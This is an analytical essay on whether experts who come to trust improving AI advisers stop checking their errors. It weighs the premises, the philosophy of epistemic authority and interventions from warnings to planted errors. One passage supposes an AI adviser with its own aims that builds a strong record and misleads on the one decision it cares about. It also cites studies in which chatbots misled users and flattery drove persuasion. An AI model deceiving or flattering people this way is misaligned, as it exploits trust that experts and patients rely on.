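The primary care physicians' results are hard to reconcile with those of Chanda and colleagues, whose physicians often accepted wrong answers that came with plausible sources. The difference in tasks may explain this. A doctor looking at a picture of a rash can compare the AI's explanation with the rash itself, whereas a doctor who is unsure which drug a guideline recommends can only check a passage that seems to answer the question against memory. If so, experts will be better protected when they can see the evidence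 for themselves than when the AI also supplies it.

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, reports that physicians became noticeably more likely to defer to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view, especially when it came with a language model's explanation. Chanda and colleagues' physicians had always committed to an answer first. A doctor who trusts an AI enough to ask it before thinking about the case would lose that advantage, and might accept a wrong answer more often than those physicians did.

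## The argument step by step, and the case for accepting advice unchecked

The idea that experts could go from ignoring AI advice to accepting its mistakes depends on five premises:

1. Some experts give AI advice little weight because it comes from an AI, whatever it says.
2. Their distrust depends on the AI's track record, so it fades when the record is good.
3. Better models have better track records.
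4. When the distrust fades, these experts do not start checking the content of the advice instead.
5. The errors that better models still make are hard to spot.

If all five premises are true, and the experts find out how often the AI is right, they will end up with no protection of their own against its remaining errors. This conclusion follows logically, but the premises are mostly empirical.

The claim that better models have better records comes closest to being true by definition, because a more accurate model gets more answers right on the same questions. But people may ask a better model harder questions. Suppose an AI gets 95% of easy questions and 70% of hard ones right, and one in five questions is hard. Overall, it gets 90% right. If its successor gets 97% of easy questions and 78% of hard ones right, but users now ask it hard questions three times out of five, its overall record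 falls to about 86%.

The evidence that experts discount advice because it comes from an AI is mixed. The dermatologists who seldom followed advice, whether it was right or wrong, may simply have been attached to their own answers. The national security professionals gave human advice little weight too, so an AI's good record might not persuade them to follow its advice.

For students who learned the correct answers, there is good evidence that distrust depends on the AI's track record. There isn't good evidence of this for students who didn't learn them, and nobody has tested it on sceptical experts.

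The argument depends mostly on the premise that people who stop distrusting an AI don't start checking its answers closely instead. They might, so logic alone can't settle this. The students who had seen a chatbot be right four times accepted almost all of its false answers, which supports the premise. Programmers also approved more AI-written code over time and commented on it less, but that may be because the code improved.

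As for the last premise, physicians often gave up correct answers when a source seemed to support the AI's wrong one. This shows that one system's errors were hard to spot, but not that errors become harder to spot as models improve. They plausibly do, because developers and users notice obvious errors first.

Even if every premise is true of some experts, the group could be small. If 40% of a profession discounted AI advice because of its source, half of those would change their minds after the AI built a good record, and half of those would not take up checking, the argument would apply to 10% of the profession. But people who trusted the AI from the start are just as exposed to its errors if they don't check its advice. The first three premises only explain how sceptics might also come to accept advice unchecked.

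### Objections to the premises

The experts who distrust AI may not be the ones who later accept all its advice. The falling rejection rates in the hospital study don't track individual radiologists, and the rate among the most sceptical group later rose again. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have deferred too much at first and then returned to more independent judgment. If so, uncritical acceptance might be temporary.

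That is possible, though a few decisions could have produced the rise. Patients would also be no safer if more trusting colleagues replaced the sceptics, because the department would lose the same safeguard. The argument would then hold for the department, though not for individual experts.

Another objection is that experts check content as part of their work, whether or not they distrust the AI. A study of more than 32,000 scans supports this. Radiologists found the 15% of confirmed lung clots that the software had missed, according to RT, a publication on respiratory care. In the hospital study, radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had also flagged in 8.9% of scans and one that it had not flagged in 1.6%, so about 15% of their diagnoses came without an alert.

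Some of those extra diagnoses may have been wrong. Among patients who had another scan within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot on 54% of the second scans. Either the first diagnosis was wrong or the clot had cleared by then.

More importantly, finding a clot the AI missed is different from rejecting a false alert. When the AI finds nothing, the radiologist still has to read the scan as usual, whereas a false alert points to a particular spot and supplies an answer. The very experienced radiologists who saw wrong suggestions on mammograms rated fewer than half of those images correctly. Experts do some checking, but not enough to dismiss the argument.

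Distrust may also outlast the faults that caused it, as it did for the Dalhousie participants, whose trust kept falling while their aid improved. Sceptics who stayed distrustful would avoid the AI's errors, but as the AI improved they would also reject more and more correct answers.

Finally, institutions may catch errors that individual experts miss. A second doctor can review a diagnosis, a pharmacist can stop a prescription, and automatic tests can reject faulty code. These safeguards are a good objection to any claim that patients or customers will be unprotected. But they don't show that the experts themselves still catch errors, and the objection fails if the second doctor relies on the same AI.

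### When following nearly everything gives better answers

The most serious objection is that there is no problem even if all five premises are true. If an AI is good enough, people may get more answers right by following it without checking.

Take 100 disagreements between an expert and an AI on questions with two possible answers, and suppose that the AI is right in 90:

| Advice the expert follows | Correct advice refused | Wrong advice accepted | Final answers right |
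|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| 80% of correct and 15% of wrong advice | 18 | 1.5 | 80.5 |
| 95% of all advice | 4.5 | 9.5 | 86 |
| All | 0 | 10 | 90 |

The expert who checks the content of the advice accepts only 1.5 wrong answers but does worse than the one who follows 95% of the advice without checking it. In the earlier example, where the AI was right in only 60 cases, checking with the same skill gave by far the better result. At these rates, following 95% of the advice unchecked becomes the better policy once the AI is right in more than about 84 of the 100 disagreements.

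The checker loses because most of their objections are now mistaken. They overrule the AI 26.5 times and are right in only 8.5 of those cases. On questions with two possible answers, overruling the AI improves accuracy only if the expert is right more than half the time they do it. A checker who catches 85% of the wrong answers would do worse than someone who accepts everything if they also rejected more than about 9% of the correct ones.

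But the expert can keep checking and demand stronger grounds for overruling the AI. In the signal detection model introduced earlier, a checker with the same ability to tell correct advice from wrong does best here by following about 98% of the correct advice and 59% of the wrong advice. That gives 92.5 right answers, more than any row in the table. So this expert does best to check leniently, as long as they know how good the AI is and adjust their checking to match.

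The remaining reason to accept advice unchecked is that checking takes time and effort, as in Dell'Acqua's model of recruiters. If checking takes ten minutes per disagreement, the lenient checker spends almost 17 hours on 100 disagreements to gain 2.5 right answers, or nearly seven hours for each one. That could be worthwhile for a cancer diagnosis, but not for most everyday decisions. A doctor might also do more good by spending the time with patients.

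### Letting an authority's judgment replace one's own

Philosophers had a version of this debate about human authorities before applying it to AI. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that people should sometimes let an authority's judgment replace their own reasons instead of weighing the two together. He called this pre-emption, and Linda Zagzebski extended the idea from political authority to belief.

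Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, calls the main argument for accepting advice unchecked the Track Record Argument. Raz imagines someone who knows that an authority is right more often than they are, and who gives its view some extra weight in each disagreement. When the extra weight leads the person to adopt the authority's view, they make mistakes as rarely as the authority does, but in all other cases they keep their own, higher error rate. The person can therefore do as well as the authority only by following it every time.

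In the example above, an expert who follows the AI in 70 of the 100 disagreements, chosen without regard to who is right, gets 63 of those 70 right and 3 of the other 30, for a total of 66. An expert who follows the AI in all 100 gets 90 right.

Zagzebski adds evidence from experiments in which people and rats predict which of two lights will flash. If the green light flashes 75% of the time, people tend to predict green 75% of the time, which makes them right in 62.5% of cases. Rats predict green every time, so they are right in 75% of cases.

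The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* describes a further condition, content-independence. If the authority had believed the opposite, the follower would have had reason to believe the opposite too. Someone who follows an AI in this way judges only the source, and on this view reason can require such uncritical acceptance.

Lackey objects that letting an authority's word replace all of a person's other reasons leaves that person unable to notice when the authority goes badly wrong. Suppose a doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. The advice seems absurd because it conflicts with everything else the patient knows about pills. But if the doctor's word has replaced all those other reasons, the patient has no grounds left to doubt it.

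Zagzebski replies that such advice can give the patient reason to stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey takes this as a concession, because the patient has to compare the advice with other evidence to reach that conclusion. The rule then becomes to follow an authority unless there is strong evidence against doing so, which is much the same as weighing the evidence.

Lackey also points out that people can follow an authority every time without discarding their own reasons, if they treat its advice as strong enough to outweigh those reasons in every ordinary case. They would then get as many answers right as the rats and could still recognise an absurd answer.

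She argues that people would do even better to follow the authority unless they are certain it is wrong or its claim is highly doubtful. This depends on how reliable their certainty is. If an AI is right on 90% of questions and its errors are independent of the expert's, an expert who is certain should overrule it only if answers given with such certainty are right more than 90% of the time. An experienced specialist might pass that test, but the participants in the chatbot experiments would have failed it, since nearly half of their most confident answers were wrong.

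Lackey's final worry is that people who lose faith in an authority they have followed for years may have little else to rely on. They will have ignored other evidence and missed chances to think the subject through. The endoscopists who found fewer growths without AI after using it routinely may be an example, if the AI caused the decline.

In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann defends a more limited form of Raz and Zagzebski's position. An expert has usually considered all of a layperson's evidence and weighed it better. A layperson who adds that evidence to the expert's verdict counts it twice or weighs it badly. Grundmann compares this to learning that red light is shining on an object that looks red. The object still looks red, but its appearance is no longer evidence of its colour.

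The comparison also answers Lackey's question about how advice can still seem absurd. The layperson's old reasons no longer count as evidence, but they can still produce a strong feeling that the expert is wrong. For Grundmann, that feeling alone doesn't justify rejecting what the expert says. For example, if a rope tied tightly around the equator were lengthened by 12 metres, most people would expect almost no gap between rope and ground, but the gap would be 1.9 metres all the way round.

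Laypeople can still reject absurd advice on grounds outside the expert's subject, such as the views of other experts. In the book *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking*, Grundmann aims to take expert authority seriously without exempting it from rational scrutiny by laypeople, according to the Social Science Research Council.

Grundmann's version is more convincing than the original, but it was designed for laypeople. It applies only when the person has no reason to think they have relevant evidence that the authority hasn't considered. Doctors often have such evidence, because they have examined and questioned the patient and seen how an earlier treatment went.

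### Whether an AI can be an authority

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that some AI systems may qualify as authorities because they are more reliable than their users in a particular field. But he thinks the objections to letting an authority replace one's own reasons are stronger for AI than for people. A good record may lead users to assume that the AI has already considered whatever they know. An AI may also give no sign of trouble, such as the hesitation or self-contradiction that human experts sometimes show. A system that returns only a verdict takes away the user's reasons without supplying new ones. This last objection applies less to chatbots, which do supply reasons, though those reasons may be wrong.

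Lange proposes that people treat an AI's answer as one reason among others. They should withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which somebody has validated the AI.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees with it.
- The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

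Otherwise, they should defer. This list is sensible, but it can miss a single bad argument from a generally reliable AI. The AI that recommended adenosine for a patient with asthma was answering a familiar kind of medical question, so a physician who didn't read its answer closely would have no reason to think it had overlooked the asthma. A physician who did would see that the reasoning left out the asthma, and both Lange's rule and Grundmann's would then allow the physician to overrule the AI. So even under these rules, the physician has to read the answer to know whether deferring is justified.

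Other philosophers dispute whether AI should have this status. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that expertise requires understanding, which AI systems lack, and denies that people are obliged to rely on a highly accurate AI. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, answer a similar objection by arguing that an AI could be a source of authority without being an expert, and that it may be both an expert and a scientific instrument. Kerasidou and Kerasidou, in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, ask what a medical AI can be said to know.

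For someone deciding whether to follow an answer, the adviser's reliability matters more than whether it is said to "understand" the subject. People can rely on a thermometer even though it understands nothing about fever. Understanding matters more in unusual cases, because an adviser that understands its subject is more likely to notice that its normal methods don't apply.

### Where a good average misleads

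The Track Record Argument relies on averages. An AI that is right in 90 of 100 disagreements can still be a poor guide to a particular decision, partly because some mistakes do more harm than others. In the example, the strict checker made more mistakes than the person who followed 95% of the advice, but accepted eight fewer wrong answers from the AI. The strict checker does less harm overall if accepting a wrong answer is more than about 1.7 times as harmful as refusing a correct one.

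Accepting advice can also make sense when one kind of error does more harm than the other. Lung clots kill over 30% of untreated patients, and appropriate treatment lowers that to below 10%. Ignoring a true alert is therefore usually worse than treating a false alarm, although blood thinners can cause serious bleeding. A radiologist might reasonably accept doubtful alerts while checking the AI's all-clears with particular care.

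Averages for individual users also don't show what happens when everyone relies on the same AI. Imagine a panel of three doctors who are each right 85% of the time, make independent errors and decide by majority vote. The panel is right about 94% of the time. Each doctor would do better individually by adopting the answers of an AI that is right 90% of the time, but if all three did so, the panel's accuracy would fall to 90%. The doctors would also never disagree, so nothing would alert them to a mistake. The same error could recur in every hospital that used the system.

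A record can also become out of date when the cases change. Suppose an AI is right in 95% of disagreements about familiar cases and 45% of those about unfamiliar ones. If one case in ten is unfamiliar, it is right 90% of the time overall. If a new disease makes half the cases unfamiliar, that figure falls to 70%. Someone who still follows 95% of its advice would then get 68 of 100 disagreements right. The strict checker would get 81.5, slightly more than before, assuming they could judge the new cases as well as the old ones.

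The greatest difficulty is an adviser with aims of its own. An honest adviser may make errors on any question, but one that wants a particular outcome can give good advice on 99 matters in which it has no stake and bad advice on the one it cares about, so its 99% record is no guide to that decision. *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* raises a related problem for the view that an expert's word should replace a person's other reasons. Hexsel defends a narrower version of the view and argues that accepting it does not leave people defenseless against predatory authorities.

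People may struggle to recognise such an adviser even after they notice its errors. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students whose chatbot had been wrong four times thought it almost as likely that it had made honest mistakes (an average rating of 5.7 out of 7) as that someone had instructed it to mislead them (5.9). Across all four experiments, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, so a flattering adviser can build trust without being right.

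Finally, some experts are there to catch the AI's errors, and they contribute nothing if they accept every answer, however accurate the AI is. Knowable Magazine describes radiologists moving into this role, in which they evaluate AI decisions that are nearly all correct and look for the rare exceptions. Paul Yi, a radiologist at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, says that this requires "a whole mental rewiring".

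The strict checker in the example would also do harm if their objections were final, because they would correct 8.5 errors and overturn 18 right answers. But an objection can lead to a further test instead. If the test always found the right answer, the strict checker's 26.5 objections would result in 98.5 right answers out of 100. The person who accepted 95% of the advice without reading it would send only five cases for testing, and the result would be 90.5 right answers.

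## What keeps experts checking content as models improve

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions, those who were sceptical of AI caught its errors more reliably. But experts whose employer tells them to be sceptical may just accept less advice overall, including correct advice. A measure to improve checking should lead experts to reject more wrong advice without accepting less correct advice, and ideally to accept more correct advice too.

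### Telling people to be sceptical

In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) tested such an instruction in four experiments with 131 people, about half students in a laboratory and the rest online. Some participants sorted geometric shapes into two types, using rules they had to work out from examples. Others judged whether pictures of faces and objects were real photographs or AI-generated. Everyone first classified 216 images alone. Within ten days, they repeated the task with advice from a supposed AI whose answers the researchers had made up.

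The advice was correct about 90% of the time in the first third of the session. Its accuracy then dropped to 75%, 60% and 45%, and returned to 90% for the last third. Both groups had read that the AI was good at the task but could make mistakes. One group also read that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it.

| Instruction | Adopted correct advice when wrong alone | Kept a right answer against wrong advice |
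|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3,044 of 4,111 (74.0%) | 1,329 of 2,038 (65.2%) |
| Stay sceptical | 2,583 of 3,474 (74.4%) | 1,181 of 1,797 (65.7%) |

The instruction made almost no difference to either rate. Advice improved d′, a finer measure of how well each person could tell the two kinds of image apart, slightly less in the sceptical group overall (by 0.85, against 0.89 in the other group). The sceptical group benefited a little less from correct advice, and wrong advice hurt them about as much as it hurt the others. The overall difference is small enough to be due to chance, and it went the other way in one of the four experiments.

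Participants noticed that the AI had got worse. Their trust fell and their distrust rose, but only after the advice had dropped below 75%, and neither recovered when the advice improved. (According to the article's abstract, trust rose, but its results and Peters's account in Paderborn University's *AI study shows* both show a fall.) Yet participants performed as well with the AI in the last third as in the first. Their lower trust had not made them any better at finding its remaining errors.

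The experiments have limits. Participants saw the instruction only at the start, and the AI gave no reasons, so they could check only the image. Because they had given their first answers on an earlier day, some apparent switches may have been unrelated to the advice. None of the participants took part as experts.

Other warnings have worked better. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark or light cells. In the first of three experiments, with 175 students, those who read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed its wrong advice less than those who read that it was right 80% of the time. A general warning also helped, but people who received it still made more errors than those who worked without AI.

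The difference may be due to how easy the advice was to check. Anyone could compare the number of dark and light cells, whereas some of Peters and Scharlau's participants never worked out the rules for the shapes. A warning can remind people to check advice, but they still need to know what to look for. The warning may also need repeating, since Peters and Scharlau cite a study in which a disclaimer that stayed on screen did reduce over-reliance.

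### Answering before seeing the advice

Experts who must answer before seeing the AI's advice have to examine the case, and they will notice if the AI disagrees. But they will also have their own answer to defend.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's conclusions along with the X-ray, and eight saw them only after giving a provisional diagnosis. The clearest comparison uses findings on which radiologists seldom disagree:

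| | Radiologists right when the AI was right | Radiologists right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI's conclusions at once | 96% | 62% |
| Answered first | 94% | 66% |

Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice were slightly more accurate when the advice was wrong and slightly less accurate when it was correct, as would be expected if they simply accepted less of it. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers, about 5% of those that differed from the AI's. The differences in accuracy are uncertain because there were so few radiologists.

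Answering first did not take noticeably longer, but radiologists who did so found the AI less useful, and when they disagreed with it they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

A larger trial also found no clear advantage. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 physicians diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who answered first scored 82% and those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, not a significant difference. However, the second group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The scores don't separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong, so they can't show whether either order improved checking.

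The trial also showed that a physician's answers can influence a chatbot's analysis. Physicians who answered first gave their answers to the AI, which was supposed to analyse the case independently. In a sample of these cases, the AI's own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. A physician could easily mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. To prevent this, the AI would have to finish its analysis before it received the physician's.

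Even if answering first doesn't improve checking, it gives a hospital the record it needs to measure adoption and resistance.

### Having to engage with the reasons

Some systems make people do some thinking before they can accept an answer, a technique called cognitive forcing. The best-known test is by Buçinca and colleagues (2021). *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that forcing reduced over-reliance in that test more than ordinary explanations did, but people disliked the versions that worked best.

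Ghosh and colleagues tried the technique on longer AI output. Their 214 online participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, three of which contained errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to work out what would happen if a step changed, and a third had to do both. A fourth group had no extra questions.

The group that identified assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts and rejected the fewest sound ones. But the only group it significantly outperformed was the one that answered the what-if questions. No form of forcing did significantly better than asking no questions, although the researchers write in their abstract that the assumptions exercise reduced over-reliance. In an adjusted analysis, that exercise appears to lower accuracy, but the analysis also reverses which tasks were harder, so the researchers may have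 coded the outcome backwards.

Participants rated the what-if questions as more helpful, even though the people who answered them accepted the largest number of faulty drafts. An employer who chose between such tools by asking staff which they preferred could pick the wrong one.

Requiring extra work can also backfire if only the people who object have to do it. When participants in *Bias in the Loop* had to correct the errors they flagged, they engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. Reviewers who can accept an AI's answer with a click but must write a paragraph to reject it have the same incentive to let errors through.

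Professionals may need less forcing than these participants did. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) identified four studies that found no automation bias, all of which gave experts tasks like those in their own work. Three other studies with such tasks found only weak evidence of it. People with no stake in a task may accept the AI's answer just to finish sooner.

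### Support matched to the task

The best evidence for raising both measures comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 people ten logic questions each from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with answers from an AI that was right on six of them. Four groups of 20 saw different kinds of support:

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong |
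|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| The AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| The AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |

People who read the AI's explanations got 72.5% of the questions right, compared with 60% for the AI alone. The two columns don't quite measure adoption and resistance, because nobody recorded what participants would have answered on their own. Still, if participants had only become more willing to accept advice, the first column would have risen and the second would have fallen. Even with the best support, participants failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

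The same kind of explanation did not help with visual puzzles, in which people worked out the missing piece of a pattern. Participants who read the AI's explanations corrected 16.2% of its wrong answers, while those who saw its probabilities corrected 37.5%, though this difference could be due to chance. In a separate experiment with 27 people, explanations made participants more confident but not more accurate.

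Earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) suggests that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone. A logic question contains all the information needed to answer it, so the reader can check each step of the explanation against the text. A description of a visual pattern is harder to check without solving the puzzle.

For the physician whose AI recommended adenosine for a patient with asthma, this suggests listing the drug's dangers next to the patient's medical history. A longer explanation of the heart rhythm would have made the recommendation more convincing without drawing attention to the asthma. Nobody seems to have tested whether this kind of support still works after months of good advice, when an expert may stop reading it.

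### An AI that stays silent when unsure

An AI could also withhold advice that is likely to be wrong and leave the expert to decide alone. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, 455 people made eight personal finance decisions. The AI advised one group on every decision but withheld advice from the other group on two. The second group had read that the AI would give advice only when it was likely to help.

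Both groups received advice on the last two decisions. Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, those whose AI had sometimes been silent accepted the advice 53.3% of the time, compared with 38.2% for those whose AI had always advised. Among everyone else, acceptance was slightly lower after silence (68.1% against 73.4%), but that difference could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that confident people find it tiring to keep weighing advice against their own judgment. When the AI always advised, these people accepted less of its advice as the session went on, even though the advice was always sound.

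Silence may therefore help win over sceptics, but the experiment can't show whether they would still catch errors, because it included none. The experts were self-rated and weren't necessarily professionals. People who believe that an AI speaks only when it has something useful to add might check its answers less.

Real abstention would also make the AI's track record look better. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. If it instead declines to answer 150 of them, including 60 it would have got wrong, it makes 40 errors in 850 answers. The expert is better off, but now sees an error about once in 21 answers instead of once in ten. The remaining errors are the ones the AI failed to identify as doubtful, and the expert has had less practice at finding errors.

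### Planted errors and known answers

When real errors are rare, an employer can plant some. Airport security does this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. In a hospital, the AI system would occasionally show a wrong recommendation, record whether the doctor accepted it, and reveal the error before anyone acted on the recommendation.

Nobody seems to have directly tested whether planted errors keep experts checking an AI's arguments. Vicente and Matute describe studies in which people who saw an AI fail early followed its advice less, but they warn that a bad first impression can also make people too reluctant to use it. Peters and Scharlau's participants saw many errors and lost trust without becoming better at using the advice. Planted errors might therefore make experts distrust an AI again without getting them to resume checking its arguments.

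Regular feedback on real cases can make experts trust a good AI too much, because it confirms that the AI is good. In the conversation experiments, a confirmed good record made people accept false arguments too. Feedback on planted errors would also show experts how often they themselves let a wrong answer through.

It takes many cases to measure how reliably an expert catches planted errors. Suppose a radiologist reads ten relevant scans a month, and one AI answer in 50 is a planted error. The radiologist would see one planted error every five months, and seeing 20 would take more than eight years. Even then, a result of 14 caught out of 20 would be uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. A department of 20 such radiologists would see 20 planted errors in five months, so it could soon detect a change in the department's overall performance, but not in one radiologist's.

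Planting more errors would give faster results but make the AI look less accurate than it is. If an AI is right 99% of the time, replacing one answer in 50 with a planted error roughly triples the share of wrong answers that users see. They might then reject more correct advice, so the hospital would also need to track how often they reject answers known to be right.

### Checks outside the expert

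An organisation can also move part of the checking to somebody or something else. For example, a second person can settle disagreements between the first person and the AI. Using existing data, Berger and colleagues calculated that this approach would be right 4.45 percentage points more often, on average, than giving one person the AI's advice. The second person would have to step in for 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

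The second person accepted more of the AIs' correct answers than people who received advice did, but also more of their wrong ones. The arrangement still did better overall because the AIs were right 77% of the time.

Consulting a second person only when the first disagrees with the AI also can't catch errors that the first person and the AI share. Suppose each person is right 85% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The final answer is right in 95.2% of cases, and in 1.5% an error passes because the first person and the AI agree on it. If the first person starts copying the AI's answer, accuracy falls to 90%, as it did for the panel of three doctors. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye photographs, makes the same point about shared errors.

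Professionals have tried a related arrangement in breast screening, where two readers normally examine each mammogram. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the AI replaced the first reader. When the first reading was wrong, the second reader's odds of making the right final decision were about twice as high if the reading came from the AI as if it came from a person. Second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. Although they were better at correcting the AI's errors, final accuracy was lower with the AI (80.8% against 85.0%) because it raised so many more false alarms.

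Mathematics and programming allow stricter checks. A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from the rules. It accepts valid proofs and rejects invalid ones however persuasive they look, so people who rely on it can accept more correct proofs and reject more wrong ones. But it doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. If a programmer asks only for proof that a program always returns a sorted list, a program that always returns an empty list will pass, because an empty list counts as sorted.

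A test suite, which runs a program on chosen examples, checks even less. A dose calculator can pass every test for adults and still give a dangerous answer for a baby if nobody wrote a test for babies. If an AI writes both the program and the tests, it may overlook the same case in both. Someone who knows the subject still has to check what the proof establishes or what the tests cover, though this is often much quicker than checking every line of the answer.
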